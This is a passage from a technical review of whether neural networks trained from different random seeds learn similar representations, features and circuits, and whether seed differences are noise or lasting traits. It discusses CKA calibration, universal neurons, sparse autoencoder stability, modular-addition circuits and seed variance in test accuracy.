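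| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed only | HANS, same-words shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
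| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of a 14-layer ResNet | Damaged CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The last row covers fully independent runs, while the two rows above it mix independent runs with runs that share a pretrained model. All the scores nearly fail in the last row. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these experiments, or that it is harder to account for both seeds at once. The benchmark is also incomplete for comparing runs because it uses only accuracy, and equally accurate runs can disagree widely, as D'Amour and colleagues' runs did on ObjectNet.

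### Calibrating a score against chance

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that capable networks converge, based on similarity scores that rise with a model's ability. Gröger and colleagues argue that two faults inflate such scores in larger models.

Greater width and depth can both raise similarity scores even when representations are unrelated. CKA is above zero for unrelated representations, and its chance level rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For independent random noise in d neurons, measured on n inputs, CKA averages roughly d ÷ (n + d), so 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs give about 0.5. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level but does not remove it. Depth matters because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 30-layer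 models have 900 pairs, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models. In simulations with pure noise, the best CKA was clearly higher for pairs of 128-layer models than for pairs of 2-layer models.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the picture of a cat might now go with the caption of a truck, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
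3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. The 191st lowest is the threshold τ, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Replace the real score s by (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or by 0 if s is not above τ.

If the reported figure is the best score over all pairs of layers, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, finds the best score after each shuffle, and calibrates the real best score against the shuffled ones.

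Networks A and C show why step 2 is needed. Of the 24 possible orders of the four pictures, a third give a CKA of 0.97, a third give 0.24 and a third give 0, so the threshold is 0.97 and the calibrated score is 0. With only four inputs, even a CKA of 0.97 is no evidence that the representations are related.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the 1,024 captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues had used. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of overlap does not depend on width and calibration therefore changes little. A version of CKA that considers only nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so Gröger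 and colleagues conclude that models do not share even local distances.

Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern. But a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, and a calibrated score near zero means only that the data do not show more similarity than chance.

### Whether calibration removes a real trend

In reply, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can make the trend vanish. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions along which its activations vary substantially), which differs from layer to layer. When the best score over all pairs of layers is calibrated, the threshold follows the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score.

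Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 because one of its layers has a high effective dimension. The calibrated scores are (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.29 for the small model and (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20 for the larger one. The calibrated score falls with size even though the raw score rises.

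Shi and colleagues found this in real model families. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between the best CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Sizes (billions of weights) | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

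In Pythia the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues could predict the thresholds in the last three families from features of individual models, before they computed scores for the new models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that whether representations converge globally remains an open question.

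The reply convincingly criticises the method, but it does not establish that CKA converges. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no trend across them can be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the best, but it reversed to −0.88. The result at fixed layers also depends on clipping extreme values before scaling each activation vector to unit length, as Huh and colleagues did. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, this gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, while scaling without clipping gave −1.00 and −0.92. The reversal also affects neighbour overlap, which Gröger and colleagues found to be robust, so a small technical choice can reverse the trends under debate.

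### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which inputs are neighbours with global measures that depend on distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that these measures differ both in scale and in what they compare. To separate the two effects, they added a global measure that does not compare distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then counted the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

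After calibration, the overlap of trees was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by counting a shared neighbour or link in full only if its length is the same in both models. A parameter τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39.

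| Tolerance τ | Share of neighbour score that remains | Share of tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The growth with model size also faded as the tolerance tightened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances. Their figures are roughly what one would get if the two models' lengths for a shared link typically differed by 10% to 20%. Differences of that size make a poor match under a tolerance of 0.01, but they don't mean that the distances are unrelated.

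The evidence that global structure converges is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but in the BLOOMZ family their increase with model size was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

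### Untrained models that score higher

Calibration by shuffling removes the similarity that unrelated representations would show, but not similarity that comes from the input or the architecture, which two networks can share before any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured similarity before and after training in 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialized versions. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

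Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, and that much of the measured similarity comes from the transformer architecture. Their CKA scores are not corrected for chance, and the chance level may be considerable because models of this size have more than a thousand neurons per layer and the comparison used only 800 inputs. Chance cannot explain the neighbour result, since unrelated models would share only about 0.6% of their neighbours (5 in 799). A more likely cause is that all the models received the same prompts, and even a random network tends to give similar activations to prompts with similar wording. The comparison does not test Huh and colleagues' claim, which is about a trend with ability. But it does mean that a high score between two trained models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing, unless it exceeds the score of their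 untrained versions. Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the same kind of baseline for stitching.

CKA also did not reliably indicate whether two models gave the same answer. In 83 of 91 pairs, it was higher on problems where the models' answers differed (0.951 on average) than on problems where they matched (0.906). This comparison is flawed because raw CKA rises as the number of inputs falls, and the two groups differ in size. CKA varied much more by layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

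### What survives for runs of one recipe

Most of this dispute concerns models of different sizes and kinds. Networks trained with the same recipe have the same width and depth, so the similarity expected by chance is about the same for every pair, and neither of the faults that Gröger and colleagues describe can easily make one pair score higher than another. A baseline is still needed to judge how high the scores are.

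The best evidence that networks trained from different seeds are similar comes from comparing which inputs they place close together. Shi and colleagues measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of each input overlapped between two models, using sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Larger sets test similarity at a finer scale. From the smallest set to the largest, the median overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. For four pairs of Pythia models with 410 million weights, trained from different seeds, the fitted slope implies a fall of only about 4%, so their agreement extends to a fine scale.

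Distances are less certain to match between networks, as the halved neuron in network B illustrates. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. As in other linear networks, the second matrix can cancel any invertible change to the compressed representation, so many representations are equally good. They prove that if training follows the gradient in very small steps, with no other influence on the weights, the starting weights determine which of these representations a run reaches. The CKA of two runs then stays below 1 however much data they are trained on.

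In experiments without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached it from 4,096 examples onwards. Starting from small weights had the same effect. More data alone was therefore not enough to make the runs converge on the same distances, which depended on a routine training choice.

Real networks followed this only in part. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures from CIFAR-5m, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and compared the representations just before the last layer. They had predicted that runs without weight decay would often disagree on neighbours, but all 96 pairs agreed within the tolerance they had set in advance. Distances differed more between runs than outputs did, and weight decay removed that excess. So for these classifiers, neighbourhoods stayed similar when the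 seed changed under every recipe tested at that dataset size, while agreement on distances depended on the recipe.

Training on more tasks may also raise similarity scores. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compares networks trained from three seeds on tasks such as computing distances. With one task, the CKA between seeds could vary considerably. With two tasks it was at least 0.89, and it rose as more tasks were added. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer solutions are possible when a network must perform more tasks. However, the scores are not calibrated against chance, and additional tasks could also raise the chance level by adding directions to the representation.

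Training networks to have a higher CKA does not necessarily make their representations more similar by other measures. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), which studies representations learned from different subjects' neural data, added a reward for CKA to the training objective. CKA rose on the training batches, but agreement between subjects on new data, measured by correlating the pairwise distances among inputs, fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The random seed accounted for 57% to 69% of the variance in the study's representational measures, so a similarity score from one or two runs can reflect those particular runs more than the training method.

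## Whether the same features and circuits recur across runs

Similarity scores compare whole layers, so two networks can score highly and still reach their answers by different steps. To compare the steps, researchers look at neurons, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in activation space that may not line up with any one neuron. A circuit is a group of neurons, features or attention heads that carry out a computation together through the weights connecting them.

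*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four things that two networks might share: the function from inputs to outputs, the algorithm that computes it, the information in their representations, and the individual parts that do each job. Two networks can share any of the first three without sharing the parts.

### Neurons that match across five seeds

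Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five and, like Li and colleagues, matched each neuron in the first model to its most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. A layer with thousands of neurons will contain a fairly good match by chance, so from each match's correlation they subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of that layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5.

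In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they compared too few sizes to tell. Neurons with a good match in one of the four other models usually had one in all four.

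Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be rarely active, and many have a clear role. Some respond to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have a neuron that responds to that letter. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to a position in the text, or to a topic such as places in Canada. In the later layers, most universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. A few change how confident the model is but hardly affect which token it ranks first.

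Most individual neurons did not recur across the five models, but the division of work between layers was similar in all of them. Neurons that raise the probability of a set of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that lower it became more common at the very end.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The share depends heavily on the arbitrary threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

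Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is doubtful because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it would be surprising if a language model hardly needed them. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, so switching them off would probably do more damage per neuron even if they had no counterparts in other models.

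### The same tool run twice on one network

The low share of universal neurons may only mean that neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a feature that two networks share could be spread over different groups of neurons in each.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a trained network to separate such features. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each number in the list, and it rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its number. For example, an SAE might rebuild the vector for a sentence about a rainy football match in Glasgow from a few dozen directions, including one for football, one for Scotland and one for weather. The full set of directions is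 called the SAE's dictionary.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. If SAEs trained on two networks find different features, the networks may differ, or the SAEs may have split up the same activations in different ways. To measure the second effect alone, researchers train several SAEs with different seeds on one network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of entries were shared.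 For an SAE with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test, but its closest partner in another SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

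How many entries are shared depends heavily on the SAE's design. Sharing fell with larger dictionaries and with more entries active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that limit activity with a penalty agreed better than those that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Earlier studies with smaller penalty-based SAEs had found over 90% of entries shared on GPT-2.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found the same effect of SAE size when they used embeddings from Google's Gemini. They trained two SAEs with different seeds at each of three sizes and counted the decoder directions that they could pair at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column is calculated from their counts.

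| Dictionary size | Active entries per text | Matched across seeds | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 42 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 532 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 14,912 |

The share of entries that match falls, but the number of matches rises almost fortyfold. Part of the fall may come from the number of active entries, which doubles at the largest size. The largest dictionary also trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones, so its rarer entries had less chance to converge. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, whose test also required the encoders to match.

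Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, if so, a sufficiently good SAE must recover any atom that is common enough compared with the atoms that do not fit in its dictionary. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more of the common atoms and agree least on the rare ones. The guarantee depends on the assumption that atoms exist, and it is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, far slower than the growth in the table.

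Their other experiments fit the theory better than they fit the idea that SAE features are arbitrary. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was usually close to zero and never above 15%.

Unmatched SAE features may also share structure that one-by-one matching cannot detect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across SAE seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur and that each SAE divides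 differently.

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle. One SAE might cover the plane of the circle with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every direction is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the two SAEs have no features in common, although they describe the same plane.

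A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations well has not necessarily found stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. This experiment varied the amount of data rather than only the seed.

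### Features in two different networks

The feature directions in SAEs trained on two different networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own coordinates. Researchers instead run the same inputs through both networks and look for features that are active on the same inputs.

Peng and colleagues compared features from Gemini's embeddings with features from those of Nemotron, an embedding model from Nvidia, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features each. About 11,000 pairs of features (roughly 8% of each dictionary) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) reached at least 0.5. The shared features included mechanical bearings, comments in computer code, and trade tariffs. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the search considered only the most promising candidates for each feature.

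The 8% figure is weaker evidence that the two models differ than it appears, because the SAEs themselves probably account for much of the gap. Two SAEs trained on the same Gemini embeddings, with dictionaries a quarter as large, failed to match on 45% of their directions. Measuring how much the SAEs contribute would require training several for each network. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a seed. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that SAE features span similar spaces across language models, even though individual SAEs disagree on the features.

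*PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks trained to solve equations from physics, with several network seeds for each equation and three SAE seeds for each network. The features often changed with the SAE's seed, but a measure of how far a network's behaviour depends on a small set of features stayed stable across network seeds. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the result suggests that comparing how networks respond to interventions is safer than comparing lists of features.

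### Modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out the whole computation. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

One solution that networks learn is known as the "clock". The network turns each number into an angle, which is 30° per hour on a 12-hour clock, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. It adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Since it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, it has to multiply, using identities such as

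cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so the lead is small. A second clock that turns five times as fast also gives the correct answer a score of 1, but gives the neighbours −0.87. When the two clocks' scores are added, the correct answer has a total score of 2 and the best wrong answer has 1.

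Two networks trained on modular addition can use the same algorithm with different frequencies. For a prime modulus such as 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies, and relabeling the numbers turns any one of them into any other. No frequency is better for the task, so only chance differences in training can determine which ones a network uses. A neuron tuned to one frequency in the first network may have no counterpart in the second, although both solve the problem in the same way.

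Zhong and colleagues (2023) described a second solution in *The Clock and the Pizza*. A "pizza" network adds the two arrows that point at the input numbers instead of multiplying them. On the 12-hour clock, the arrows for 9 and 5 add up to an arrow at 210°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, so the answer is still 2. This method works poorly when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, because they almost cancel and their short sum carries little information. The network then has to rely on other speeds, at which the same two numbers lie closer together.

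Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. Both turn numbers into angles, find the angle of the sum, and pick the nearest answer, and both can be right for every pair of numbers. But they find the angle by different operations, which affects their outputs. At a given frequency, the strength of a pizza network's scores depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while a clock network's does not. Two networks that always give the same answer can therefore differ in confidence, and that difference is evidence of how each one computes the answer.

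Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider class of such tasks and found "mixed evidence" for universality (quoted in Gurnee and colleagues). The networks drew their solutions from one family, but which of those solutions a particular network learned was arbitrary. These tasks favour shared solutions more than language does, because they have an exact answer and a small, complete set of inputs.

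### Four seeds of a small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared circuits in four language models that differed in their starting weights and data order. Each model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward layers. The circuit they knew best was the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. A head in the first layer passes on information about the previous token, and an induction head in the second layer uses it to find the earlier occurrence of the current token. Another head in the first layer attends to the current token. The table shows which heads, numbered 0 to 7 in each layer, play these roles.

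| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Current-token head (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Every run formed the induction circuit, so the runs share an algorithm, but they divide it among their heads differently. The number of induction heads varies between runs. The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, but reordering them cannot change how many are induction heads.

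To look for structure beyond known circuits, Wang and colleagues measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of a given token. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, indicating whether that head supports or opposes the prediction. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together. In all four models the map was long and thin, and the same kinds of token appeared in roughly the same places. Each map separated tokens that repeat an earlier sequence from word endings. All four also had a "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces, which suggests that the models learn to count spaces.

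The tokens that form the fin broke away from the rest of the map during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues examined the other seeds less closely than the first and do not know the cause.

The resemblance between the maps is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first model, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers. It runs from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads oppose, so a long, thin map is almost inevitable. Wang and colleagues also judged the similarity mainly by eye, and the mapping method can distort distances. The fin probably depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. All four models used the same tokenizer, and it often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

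## Whether seed differences are noise or lasting traits of a run

Suppose two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds score 94.2% and 94.8% on the same test set. The second network may be better in general, and would then also do better on new data. Or the two may be equally good but fail on different images, and this test set happens to contain more of the images the first gets wrong. A second test set can distinguish these cases, because a real advantage should appear on both.

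### Lucky seeds on a second test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in their seed. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best runs exceeded 95%, making about a tenth fewer errors than average.

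Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and ranked the runs on the first half. On the second half, the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the best run did no better than average. Picking a lucky seed would therefore raise the reported score without improving the network. After only 4 epochs of training, however, runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other.

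The luck disappears because the errors of fully trained networks are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Of roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 points. A run's score then behaves like a series of coin flips, one per picture, each with its own odds. If a share εᵢ of runs gets picture i wrong, the variance of the error rate on n pictures is

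(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch networks, the coin-flip formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality between runs, which would remain even on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of these differences at 0.033 points. After 4 epochs, the formula gives 0.22 and the observed figure was 0.56, so most of that spread came from real differences between runs.

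For two-class problems, one can predict without repeating the training how much test scores will vary by chance between runs. If a group of runs is calibrated in the sense of Jiang and colleagues, and the runs are equally good, the variance of their test scores is the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 pictures gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan made 511 two-class tasks out of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the formula explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks in the spread of scores.

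The networks perform equally well but compute different functions. After 128 epochs, two of Jordan's runs still disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Each network repeats its own mistakes when given the same images, so those mistakes are a lasting trait. But its errors on one set of familiar images don't predict how many it will make on another.

### Where runs differ in quality

Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy between runs equals the covariance across runs between errors on two inputs, averaged over all pairs of inputs. Runs therefore differ in true accuracy only to the extent that runs that fail on one input also tend to fail on others. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on 10% of test inputs, and half of all runs learn it and fail on all of those inputs, while the other runs fail on none of them. The shortcut alone then produces a standard deviation in accuracy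 of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, however large the test set is.

Such groups seem to be rare on familiar images and more common on unfamiliar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the real spread on five sets of test images.

| Test pictures | Real standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
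| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, two runs in a group of 50 will typically differ by more than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. This spread is small compared with that of the BERT runs on HANS. Runs that do better on one unfamiliar test set also don't generally do better on others. Accuracy on one of the five sets explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on another, except between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it explained 14%. Jordan does not know why real differences between runs appear on shifted data, but groups of errors with a common cause would produce them.

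The training recipe matters as well as the data. Doubling the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 raised the estimated real variance fivefold, but the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, so the change would be hard to notice from test scores alone.

Luck in a benchmark result comes more from the data sample than from the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Drawing a new sample of the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Each new sample also changed the test examples, and for the classification tasks the coin-flip model with equal odds for every example roughly reproduced the resulting spread. Most of what they call data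 variance is therefore probably test-set luck of the kind that Jordan measured.

### A trait that appears only after further training

Jordan tested networks that had finished training. Yang and Park, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, asked how much the seed affects what a network learns next. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code such as "p_6400". The pretraining text consisted of statements about distances, angles and similar relations between cities, so the network had to infer the map from them. They trained 278 small six-layer transformers that differed only in seed.

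Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the signed angle between two line segments connecting four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two regions and counted answers within 10° as correct. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but test accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. For 216 of the 278 models it was at most 0.205, a cutoff just above the best score of models whose pretraining never related the two regions. To rule out small differences in loss as the cause, Yang and Park also fine-tuned checkpoints from 266 of the runs, taken from the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, and it correlated at 0.84 with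 the accuracy from fine-tuning the finished models. So the trait was already present at that point, and it mostly persisted through the rest of pretraining.

Fine-tuning has a seed too, so Yang and Park measured how much of the variation came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance. That figure is inflated because they had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range from good to bad. In another, they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, and the pretraining seed explained 73.6%, which is a better estimate for arbitrary runs.

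Neither the starting weights nor the data order accounted for the result alone. Yang and Park took ten seeds, combined each one's starting weights with each of the others' data orders, and pretrained the 90 new combinations. A seed's original score did not predict how its weights scored with other orders (correlation −0.12) or how its order scored with other weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, above both of the seeds it came from. Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between weights and data order. Each new combination may instead be a fresh random draw, since Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit can lead a run to a different outcome. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has only one pretraining run per combination.

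### Copying representations and copying outputs

Yang and Park tried to identify what made the good models better by transferring it to bad ones. They continued pretraining a bad model on ordinary text, with an added penalty equal to the squared distance between its fifth-layer activations and those of a good model. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same bad model to match the good model's next-token probabilities.

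| Treatment | First bad model | Second bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the good model's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the good model's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs cut the KL divergence from the good model by more than half, but it raised the two models' agreement on the most likely token only from 81% to 83% or 84%. A sceptic could therefore say that the outputs were never fully copied. The transfer of representations also has a weakness, because the good model had to stay involved. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, the first model reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the second reached only 0.10.

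A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the representation matters. When the network received each city's true coordinates throughout training, test accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. A correct map is therefore enough for good generalization in this world, and good seeds presumably learn a more accurate map.

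Two models can produce nearly all the same outputs on pretraining text and still arrange the cities differently, because that text constrains the arrangement less than the later task does. This resembles underspecification, except that further training, rather than unfamiliar inputs, reveals the difference.

### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million weights and the ten at 410 million. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts of the form "X lives in the city of Y" and "the city of Y is in the country of Z". The training text also gave the home country of 240 of the 400 invented people. They tested the models on the home countries of the other 160, which requires combining two facts. Guessing would score 0.05.

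Under ordinary fine-tuning, the ten seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at the smaller size and between 0.30 and 0.54 at the larger. Each model was fine-tuned with one seed, so these ranges mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. The wider range at the larger size may also be partly due to the two unstable runs that van der Wal and colleagues found at that size.

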